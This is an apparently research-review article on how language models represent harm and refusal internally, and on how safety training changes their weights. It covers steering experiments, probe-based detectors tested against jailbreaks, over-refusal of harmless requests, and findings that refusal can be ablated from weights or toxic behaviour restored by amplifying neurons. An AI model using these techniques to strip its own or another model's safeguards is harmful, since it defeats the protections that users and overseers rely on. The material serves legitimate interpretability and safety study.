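Ordinary steering cannot show whether the harmfulness direction represents harm or is only a weaker version of the refusal direction, because either would cause refusals. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the model's answer should differ between the two cases.

One test adds the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" The model must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model must answer harmless requests with a word associated with refusing and harmful requests with a word associated with complying.

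Without steering, the model should answer "No" to the question about the lights. Adding the harmfulness direction should change the answer to "Certainly" if the direction makes the model represent the request as harmful, but leave it at "No" if the direction only promotes refusal. On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

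| Request | Change to the model's states | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | More often Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmless | Subtract the refusal direction | More often Certainly |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | More often No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

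The researchers obtained similar results with other wordings of the question and on Llama-3.

The inversion task provides stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed the model's state themselves and observed a change in its answer about harm. The clusters show only that states at one position vary with harm or with something that accompanies it, such as punctuation. The inversion task also separates the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, which look identical in ordinary steering because adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse it.

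The comparison is flawed, however, because the two conditions differ in where the researchers intervened as well as in the direction they used. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the inversion question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the input, including the template's closing markers. They did so because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they applied it to the request alone.

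Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It calculates the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several positions, then adds each direction to the same tokens, those before the inversion question. On both Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last token of the request was most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly". This supports the claim that information about harm is concentrated at that token.

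Attempts to reproduce the effect on other models have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter test on the Llama model compared the harm direction with a random one at matched steering strength. The harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe".

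### Different harms, similar refusals

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models represent harm as a single label or also represent the kind of harm. They calculated separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different risk categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the hate, harassment and violence category had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

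The inversion task then tested whether these differences affect behaviour. Different harmfulness directions were subtracted from harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence to make them seem harmless. At the best layer, subtracting that category's own direction made the model answer "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and the average direction across all categories in 52%. The direction for adult content also worked every time, so the model may represent some categories similarly.

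Qwen2 therefore seems to hold information about the type of harm that a detailed safe answer would need but a standard refusal would not. The similarity of the refusal directions is weaker evidence that the model discards this information before it answers, because those directions all come from the same template marker, which could make them more alike regardless of the request.

### Training a model to comply

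Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens to the harm signal when fine-tuning removes refusals. They trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and calculated the loss only on the answers. They then measured the harmfulness score of new harmful requests, which is the cluster score at the end of the request averaged over all L layers:

harmfulness score = (1/L) Σₗ sₗ(h)

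After training, the models began to comply with the new requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed, even with more training examples. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning may mainly affect the style of the response and have little effect on the model's internal judgment of harm.

A result in an appendix complicates this interpretation. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's average states at the end of the template for harmless requests and for harmful requests that it answered after fine-tuning. Because the model answered both groups, this difference should have contained little related to refusal if that position recorded only the decision to refuse. Yet adding the difference to the model's states for harmless requests still made it refuse them at high rates. The effect was only slightly weaker after training on more examples.

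The refusal representation had therefore also largely survived, even though the model had stopped refusing, so the experiment does not show that harmfulness is more deeply embedded than refusal. It also casts some doubt on the labels, because the representation at the end of the template still differed between harmful and harmless requests when the model answered both.

Neither measurement shows what made the models comply. Fine-tuning may have shifted the states for all requests towards compliance by a similar amount, in which case subtracting one average from the other would cancel the shift. It may also have altered the weights that turn these states into words. The refusal signal might still be present but too weak to cause a refusal without steering.

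The experiment is evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour while leaving harm recognisable in its internal representations. However, the models were trained to comply, which is the opposite of safe-response fine-tuning. They could already recognise harm, and this training put little pressure on that ability. The result does not show whether earlier safety training had strengthened it, though Weng and colleagues found that harm can already be read from the internal representations of base models.

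### When the internal score also fails

If models usually represent harmful requests as harmful even when they fail to refuse them, a detector based on their internal states should work well. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from the same harmfulness score. It calculates the cluster centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and classifies a request as harmful if its score is above zero. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

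Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 were both tested on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. Some were plain requests, and others used jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The table gives the percentage each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Request | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
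| Harmful but answered, no jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Jailbreak: added suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak: persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak: prompt template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

The most relevant results are for harmful requests that the models answered without a jailbreak. On Llama-2, the internal score identified 93.9% of them, so the model nearly always had an internal harm signal but answered anyway. The score identified only 59.3% on Llama-3 and 54.6% on Qwen2, so by this measure more than 40% of the harmful requests those two models answered looked harmless. The gap between recognizing harm and refusing explains many failures, but in many others the model may not have recognized the harm. Persuasive rewording also often moved the score to the harmless side,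 particularly on Llama-2.

A model may recognise that a request is harmful even when the score is low. The researchers chose zero as the threshold for simplicity and say that the best threshold may differ. The score also compares every request with a single harmful centre, although harmfulness directions vary by category. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, to the harmful centre raised the range to between 83% and 95%. The model may therefore have represented the harm in a way that the original centre captured poorly. However, these figures cover only harmful texts, so part of the gain could come from Latent Guard becoming more likely to label any text from that dataset as harmful.

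Llama-2's high score also needs some caution, because its version of Latent Guard seems to label too much as harmful outside the original test data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it caught 72.7% of unsafe inputs but correctly classified only 35.3% of safe ones. Llama-3's version caught 31.7% of unsafe inputs and correctly classified 83.5% of safe ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found a similar weakness in trained probes. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar kinds of data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns.

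The mix of failures may also vary between models for reasons unrelated to their safety data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to small models from different pretraining runs and measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model, but at 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. With only one pretrained version each of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2, it is hard to know how typical the differences between them are.

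### Features that link harm to refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used a different method to separate harm from refusal in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and often responds to a recognisable topic or kind of word. The method can therefore reveal several components within what looks like a single direction.

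The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they selected the ten features closest to the refusal direction, then estimated how much each one affected the first word of a refusal. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request and kept the 20 most influential features for each. They called the features that appeared in all seven lists refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and treated the remaining, more category-specific features as harm features.

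They then tested whether harm features help to activate refusal features. They multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template's closing markers:

suppression = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

| Model | Suppression: harm features | Suppression: random features | Fall in probability of "I": harm features | Fall in probability of "I": random features |
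|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Reversing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half, much more than reversing a far larger set of random features did. This supports the view that information about harm appears first and then helps produce a refusal. When Yeo and colleagues held Llama's refusal features at their original values, changing the harm features had little effect on whether the model refused, as expected if the harm features act mainly through the refusal features.

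However, the method itself produces some of the separation, because a feature that responded to every kind of harm would appear in all seven lists and count as a refusal feature. The initial search also kept only features close to the refusal direction, so it could miss harm features that are not involved in refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also looks for shared and category-specific features, but measures them only when the model is about to respond, so they may reflect the coming answer more than the content of the request.

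Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than for the plain version. Harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama. Llama therefore kept most of its measured harm signal while complying.

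## Recognition and refusal before and after alignment

Most experiments that separate harm from refusal used models that had already undergone safety training. To see what training changed, researchers have to take the same measurements on a base model and its aligned version. Weng and colleagues did this for 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

### Eighteen pairs of models

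The researchers used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure. The pairing makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting length or style. For every layer of every model, they trained one linear probe on the attention update and another on the MLP update. They trained each probe on 70 of the pairs and calculated its AUC on the other 30, then averaged the AUC over the layers to score harmfulness recognition.

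A probe on a module's update measures what the module adds to the residual stream, which may already contain the same information. The researchers therefore also probed the residual stream just before and after each update. If the AUC rises from 0.90 before an update to 0.93 after it, the update has made harm easier to detect in the stream.

They measured refusal writing with two fixed lists of eight words each. The refusal list includes "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance list includes "Sure", "Here" and "Step". For each layer, they subtracted the average MLP score on harmless inputs from the average on harmful ones. The sum of these differences over all layers is the model's net MLP refusal writing. They calculated its net attention refusal writing in the same way from the attention scores.

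In all 36 models, base and aligned, harm was easier to detect from the attention updates than from the MLP updates, especially in early layers. Early attention updates also made harm easier to detect from the residual stream, while MLP updates made almost no difference or made it slightly harder. Alignment did not systematically raise the average AUC for either kind of update, so base models already separate harmful from harmless requests.

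Refusal writing changed much more. Net refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs for the MLPs and in 12 for attention. The researchers also measured how this writing was distributed across the layers and how specific it was to refusal.

| Measure | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP refusal writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| MLP specificity | 1.10 | 4.20 |
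| Attention specificity | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| MLP cancellation | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Attention cancellation | 1.66 | 1.20 |

An even spread would put about 25% of the writing in the last quarter of the layers, so base models show no concentration there.

Weng and colleagues measured specificity to check whether aligned models simply make larger updates in every direction. They divided the positive refusal writing by the median result for 16 sets of unrelated control words. A value of 1 means that a module promotes refusal words no more than unrelated ones, and the MLPs of base models score roughly 1.

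Cancellation is the amount of negative writing divided by the amount of positive writing. At 0.78, the layers that push against refusal leave only 22% of the positive writing, compared with 68% at 0.32. This drop in cancellation would triple the net result even if the amount of positive writing stayed the same.

### What the total does and does not add

The rise in refusal writing is less surprising than it looks. Each score is a change in refusal evidence, so the intermediate values cancel when all the scores are added:

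total attention writing + total MLP writing = final refusal evidence − initial refusal evidence

In a chat model, every prompt ends with the same template token, so the initial value is the same for harmful and harmless requests and cancels out. The total is then the difference in refusal evidence between the two at the model's output. In the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the MLP total is 12.32 and the attention total is −0.05, which gives an output difference of 12.27. An aligned model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones should have a large total. The new information comes from the breakdown by component and layer, which shows that the MLPs account for most of the increase and in which layers they do so.

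The measure may also favour late layers, because it applies the unembedding to every state. If a middle layer forms a tendency to refuse in a format the unembedding doesn't decode, and a late layer converts it into word scores, the measure will attribute the tendency to the late layer.

The choice of words seems to matter less. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the pairs with three other word lists, two of them built from words the models used when refusing or answering. Net MLP refusal writing rose after alignment every time.

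### Different tokens, different inputs

A more serious problem is that the researchers read each aligned model at the end of the chat template, just before the answer, but read its base version at the last token of the input. Zhao and colleagues had found that aligned models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly at the end of the template. If alignment had improved recognition of harm at the end of the request, this comparison might not show it.

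The position could also explain why harm became less readable from the MLP updates, since updates at the end of the template may contain more information about the coming answer. Alternatively, alignment may have reduced the information about harm in those updates. In either case, "recognition stayed the same" is too strong a summary. The held-out set has only 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, so a single AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, although averaging over layers and models makes the overall comparison more precise.

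Weng and colleagues ran a control on six pairs, five of them from the original 18. They gave both versions in each pair the same plain text, the request followed by "Assistant response:", and took measurements from both at the final colon.

| Model pair | Net MLP refusal writing, base → aligned | Share in last quarter, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 → 6.17 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.89 → 14.65 | 72% → 79% |
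| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 → 1.06 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.67 → 4.68 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.99 → 5.58 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.72 → 7.83 | 20% → 15% |

In the control, refusal writing still increased in all six pairs, although only slightly for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-2. The shift towards late layers appeared in only two pairs, so the rise from 23% to 64% in the main comparison seems to depend partly on the chat template. The control may understate the effect of alignment, because aligned models learn to refuse in the chat format and not after a plain-text cue.

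Five of the six base models already had positive net MLP refusal writing, so some link between harmful requests and refusal words existed before alignment, most clearly in Qwen2.5. The control covered only refusal writing and did not repeat the probe comparison, so the finding that recognition does not improve still relies on readings from different positions.

Developers train an aligned model to follow instructions, use a chat format and answer ordinary questions, as well as to respond safely. We therefore cannot tell from comparing it with its base model which part of the training caused a difference between them.

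### Following the signal from attention to MLP

If attention supplies information about harm and later MLPs turn it into a refusal, blocking the MLPs should block the effect of attention. Weng and colleagues tested this by patching aligned models. They ran the models on a harmless request and, at the position just before the answer, replaced the attention updates in a few selected layers with those from the matching harmful request. In a second run, they made the same replacement and also reset the MLP updates in some later layers to their original values.

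Gemma-4-12B normally refused 14 of 100 harmless requests. It refused 58 with the attention updates from harmful requests, and 16 once the researchers had also reset the later MLP updates. For Qwen3-8B, the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. Resetting the MLP updates removed 82% of the shift in refusal evidence in Gemma-4 and 65% in Qwen3. In Qwen3.5-9B it removed only 19%, and the number of refusals hardly changed (29, 29 and 31).

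To check whether resetting any later part of the network would weaken the effect, the researchers also reset attention updates in the same later layers of three models. On 50 new pairs, resetting the MLPs removed between 27% and 83% of the shift towards refusal. Resetting attention removed 19% in one model and made the shift larger in the other two. The choice of MLP layers mattered less. In Gemma-4, resetting a random set of later MLP layers removed 74% of the shift, compared with 82% for the selected layers.

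This is good evidence that, in some aligned models, attention affects refusal largely through later MLPs. It is weaker evidence that the attention updates carry recognition of harm, because the researchers copied those updates at the end of the template, where the states may already contain a tendency to refuse. They also tested only aligned models, so the results cannot show whether alignment created this route or strengthened an existing one.

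### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so researchers can see when recognition and refusal writing appear. Weng and colleagues measured six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the start of the reasoning, at three points within it and at the start of the answer. Harm could be read from the models' internal states at all five points. The AUC fell during the reasoning and recovered at the start of the answer, perhaps because the intermediate states also carry details of the task.

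MLP refusal writing stayed low at all three points within the models' reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.94 at the same place.

A refusal can still be determined before the answer begins. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that the outcome varied much less when the reasoning text was fixed. In models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. The measure of refusal writing would miss a written plan to decline unless one of the listed refusal words was likely to come next at a measured position. The jump at the start of the answer shows where the model starts to write its refusal, which may be long after the outcome was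 determined.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* adds behavioural evidence from GPT-OSS-20B. Its author, Orion Reblitz-Richardson, inserted reasoning that described a harmless request as dangerous, and the model refused in seven out of seven cases. When he inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request, this made the model comply in six out of ten cases, and in five out of ten when he repeated the test.

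### One model followed through training

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show when a change happened. Reblitz-Richardson used OLMo-3's published checkpoints to measure its 7-billion-parameter version at 25 points during pretraining and later training. He tracked what he calls the moral subspace, three directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. One direction comes from short stories about people's actions, one from fables, and one from everyday moral judgments.

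The moral subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity with the version at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. The similarity stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through later training on human or model preferences and through reinforcement learning.

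The refusal direction developed differently. For the base model, Reblitz-Richardson calculated a precursor from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, then compared it with the aligned model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is still above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions fell below 0.070. Noise doesn't explain the low similarity, because two halves of the data gave almost identical directions. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor stabilized but moved no closer to the aligned model's refusal direction.

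Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining builds moral understanding and later training builds refusal largely from scratch. He contrasts the 0.999 with the 0.155, but these numbers cover different periods. The 0.999 comes from comparing pretraining checkpoints with the end of pretraining, so it has to approach 1. The fairer comparison is between 0.757 and 0.155, which both cover the change from base to aligned model. By that comparison, the refusal direction still differs far more from its precursor than the moral subspace does from its earlier form.

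The precursor is also an imperfect starting point. It comes from harmful and harmless requests in a base model, so it may represent harm more than refusal. He also measured it at a chat-template marker, which may carry little meaning for a model that has not learned the chat format. A low similarity could therefore reflect a change in how the model uses that position, as well as a new refusal mechanism.

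The evidence that moral understanding did not improve is also limited. A probe for moral content reached 100% accuracy at all 25 points, so it could have detected a loss but not an improvement. The model might have learned to distinguish harder cases that the test did not include.

Moral content is also different from harmfulness. One of Reblitz-Richardson's example sentences describes a woman returning extra change to a cashier, which is morally loaded but harmless. Its neutral counterpart describes her counting the change. He found that most of the harmfulness direction lay outside the moral subspace in GPT-OSS-20B, although the overlap was larger in OLMo-3. So the stability of the moral subspace doesn't show that recognition of harm was equally stable. Llorente-Saguer tested this more directly by measuring the harmfulness direction before and after tuning.

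### What a refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson then asked how much of this moral content affects refusals. His interchange test used two matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and another for help managing the employer's money honestly. He copied content from one run into the other at the token that determines how the model responds, and measured how far the state moved along the refusal direction. He ran a corresponding test for the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

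Next, he copied only the part of the content that lay along k chosen moral directions and calculated

R(k) = effect of copying k directions / effect of copying everything

On the first 23 pairs, copying everything moved the state 0.083 along the refusal direction. Copying only the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it 0.028, about 34% as far. Copying three random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson later added 19 pairs and ran the test with larger sets of moral directions.

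| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content had a larger effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying the harmfulness direction alone produced 33% of the full effect on refusal. He concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on harm and depend little on other moral content.

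With 42 pairs, the gap between judgment and refusal remains uncertain. The 95% interval for one estimate of the gap runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that a clear answer would take about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs were inconclusive on their own. Even the harmfulness direction accounts for only about a third of the effect on refusal, so much of what moves this model towards refusing remains unidentified. The test also measured movement along a direction, not refusals. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate graded set, so there were few refusals to study.

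The results were different for Llama-3.1-8B. Copying moral content at layer 12 produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgment, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 in OLMo-3. In Llama, the harmfulness direction alone produced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals seem to draw on much the same moral content as its judgments. The author chose layer 12 because Llama's refusals appear to be determined before layer 16, but acknowledges that other layers in that range would also have been reasonable choices. A test on Qwen2.5-7B with 19 pairs gave results between those for Llama and OLMo-3 and was inconclusive.

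Removing the refusal direction from the weights produced a similar split between refusal and moral judgment in two of the models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, with little change in how accurately either model judged moral scenarios. In Llama, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on the moral scenarios dropped from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 75%. Refusal and moral judgment therefore rely partly on the same internal mechanisms in Llama, and recognition and response are less separate there than in OLMo-3.

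### Two accounts of over-refusal

Harmless requests that a model refuses are a useful test of whether refusal depends on recognising harm. The model may wrongly represent such a request as harmful, or it may represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway.

Zhao and colleagues found the second pattern in Llama-2, where wrongly refused requests had negative harmfulness scores, which put them on the harmless side. Weng and colleagues found something closer to the first pattern in three aligned models. Wrongly refused XSTest requests had higher recognition scores than the XSTest requests the models answered, but lower scores than plainly harmful requests. The refused requests also had higher recognition scores in a second collection, EvoRefuse.

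The two groups measured different things.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token of the request | Last token of the chat template |
| What they read | Residual stream, averaged over all layers | Attention updates in a few selected layers |
| Score | Similarity to a harmful centre minus similarity to a harmless centre | Output of probes trained on 100 matched pairs |
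| Comparison | Zero, the point of equal similarity | Harmless requests that the model answered |

Part of the conflict arises because the two studies compare wrongly refused requests with different baselines. Suppose that harmful requests score 0.2 on average, answered harmless requests −0.2, and wrongly refused requests −0.05. The wrongly refused requests are on the harmless side of zero, as Zhao and colleagues found, but they score higher than other harmless requests, as Weng and colleagues found. A model could represent such a request as probably harmless but slightly suspicious, and refuse it because its threshold for refusal is too low.

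Token position may explain more. Zhao and colleagues also found that wrongly refused requests resembled harmful ones at the end of the template, but they interpreted this as a sign of refusal. Weng and colleagues' probes were trained on harmful requests, which aligned models mostly refuse, and harmless ones, which the models mostly answer. A probe at that position could separate the two groups by detecting the coming refusal, and would then give a high score to any request the model was about to refuse.

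However, the recognition score seems to contain some information that the refusal-writing score lacks. Weng and colleagues built Sentinel, a system that uses internal scores to decide whether to add a reminder to a request. The reminder can encourage the model to be safe, helpful, or both. They tested Sentinel on eight models, using harmless requests that each model had previously refused. With the refusal-writing score alone, the models still refused 67% of these requests. Adding the recognition score lowered this to 56% and made jailbreaks slightly less successful. The benefit was much smaller when the researchers reduced each kind of score to a single average.

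*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers another explanation, based on the training data. Harmful training requests also contain harmless material, such as an ordinary event or a plea for help, and a model may learn to refuse in response to that material too. In the paper's experiments, models were more likely to refuse harmless requests when their internal states for those requests were closer to those for the learned triggers. Rewording requests to make them less similar to the harmful training examples reduced refusals. On this account, safety training can teach a model to refuse in response to a phrase without making it represent the phrase as harmful. But phrases that often accompany harm could also raise a harm probe's score, so the explanation is compatible with both sets of measurements.

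A direct test would calculate both scores at both positions for the same wrongly refused requests in base and aligned models. If the base model already represented the requests as slightly harmful, alignment may only have set the threshold for refusal too low. If the base model represented them as harmless but the aligned model represented them as suspicious at the end of the request, before the template begins, training would have changed recognition itself.

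## How safety training changes the weights and the path through the network

Comparisons of base and aligned models found that refusal writing in the MLPs grew far more than recognition did. These comparisons don't show which weights produce the growth or how those weights act on a harmful request as it passes through the network, so researchers have to examine the weights directly.

### A detour around toxic neurons

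Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, to write less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of continuations, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable, relative to the rejected text, than it was under the original model. Safe-response fine-tuning uses neither rejected text nor a frozen copy, so findings about DPO may not apply to it.

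An MLP's update is a sum over its neurons:

MLP update = Σᵢ g(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The closer the state x is to the key, the more strongly the neuron activates, through a fixed function g, and the more of its value it adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect toxicity in online comments, then looked for neurons whose values pointed in the probe's direction. Many of those values made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of these values from the last layer's states lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

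DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Their keys and values, like the rest of the weights, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons activated less.

Much of the offset came from neurons that were almost inactive. GPT-2's function g returns a small negative number for a moderately negative input, such as about −0.05 for an input of −2. If training shifts such a neuron's value by −d, the shift adds −0.05 × (−d) = 0.05d to the residual stream. Each contribution is small, but a model has thousands of these neurons, so the contributions add up.

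To test this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten so that the neurons would activate more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before safety training, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Safety training had taught the model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but had not removed that ability.

They suspect that the changes were small and spread out because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises drift from the original model. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and others found that ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks made localised changes, which they called wrappers, in late layers.

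The offset changes the model's internal states, but not necessarily how the model recognizes harm. Lee and colleagues measured the offset on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, so a model that shifted its states the same way for every prompt, toxic or not, would have given similar results.

### Small shifts in many neurons

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, found this explanation incomplete. The researchers repeated the training on GPT-2 and three larger models. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This patch reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, whereas it should have reproduced most of it if DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations.

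| Model | Toxicity before training | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the component of its value along the toxicity direction. Either number can be positive or negative, which gives the four groups in the last column. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons where both were positive. But a neuron whose value points away from toxicity also adds to toxicity when its activation is negative. For example, a neuron with a component of −0.5 and an activation of −0.10 contributes 0.05. If training moves the activation to −0.04, the contribution drops to 0.02. In GPT-2, about half of the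 neurons that reduced toxicity were of this kind. In Llama, the four groups were almost equal in size.

Only 52% to 58% of all neurons moved in the direction that reduces toxicity. The rest moved the other way and cancelled most of the reduction. Yang and colleagues patched only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, so the last column is less impressive than it looks, and it is not surprising that the patch beat DPO in two models.

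Yang and colleagues ran a more convincing test without using the trained models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, raising or lowering each one according to the direction of the neuron's value. This brought toxicity down to DPO's level or below in all four models, though another measure of text quality got somewhat worse. Tiny shifts across many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

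Yang and colleagues set each patched neuron to the same average activation for every prompt, so these neurons could not respond to differences between prompts. Much of DPO's effect on toxic prompts may therefore not require the model to get better at telling which prompts are toxic, although Yang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

### An update that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

A model that must refuse some requests and answer others cannot rely on the same shift for all of them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using an artificial language in which they controlled exactly what counted as unsafe.

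Each input combined task tokens, which stood for operations such as "design", with text tokens, which stood for objects such as "bicycle" or "bomb". A grammar generated the text, and each task replaced every symbol in it with another according to a fixed rule. Whether an input was safe depended on the combination of task and text. Designing a bomb was unsafe, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs was safe. The researchers first taught a small transformer the grammar and the tasks. In safety training, it learned to output a "null" token, which stood for a refusal, for unsafe combinations and to carry out safe tasks as before.

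They then subtracted the weights before safety training, W, from the weights after it, and examined the difference, ΔW, in the MLPs of the last two layers. The update was small and wrote mostly into the null space, meaning output directions that W left almost unused. It responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones.

An example with two coordinates shows what this does. Suppose the layer receives (u, v), where u describes the task and v is 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones. The original weights pass on only the task, and the update adds the missing coordinate:

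W(u, v) = (u, 0)

ΔW(u, v) = (0, v)

Before training, a safe input (1, 0) and an unsafe input (1, 1) both come out as (1, 0). Afterwards the safe input still comes out as (1, 0), but the unsafe one comes out as (1, 1).

In the trained transformer, the activations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. A single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. The clusters were also farther apart in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 than in their pretrained versions. Jain and colleagues multiplied the weight change from safety fine-tuning by a factor α and added it to the original weights. Raising α from 0 to 1 separated the clusters, and raising it beyond 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

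Safety training increased the distance between safe and unsafe inputs in the network's MLPs, so the layers above them received states in which unsafe inputs stood out more. This is evidence that training changes more than the output, because changing only the final conversion of states into words would have left the distance inside the network the same.

It is less clear how far this improves the model's recognition of unsafe inputs. The update can single them out only if they already differ from safe inputs when they reach the layer, as v does in the example. The clustering measure also averages activations over the last input token and tokens in the answer, so some of the distance may reflect the "null" reply. And if a probe could already separate the clusters perfectly, moving them further apart doesn't make them easier to distinguish.

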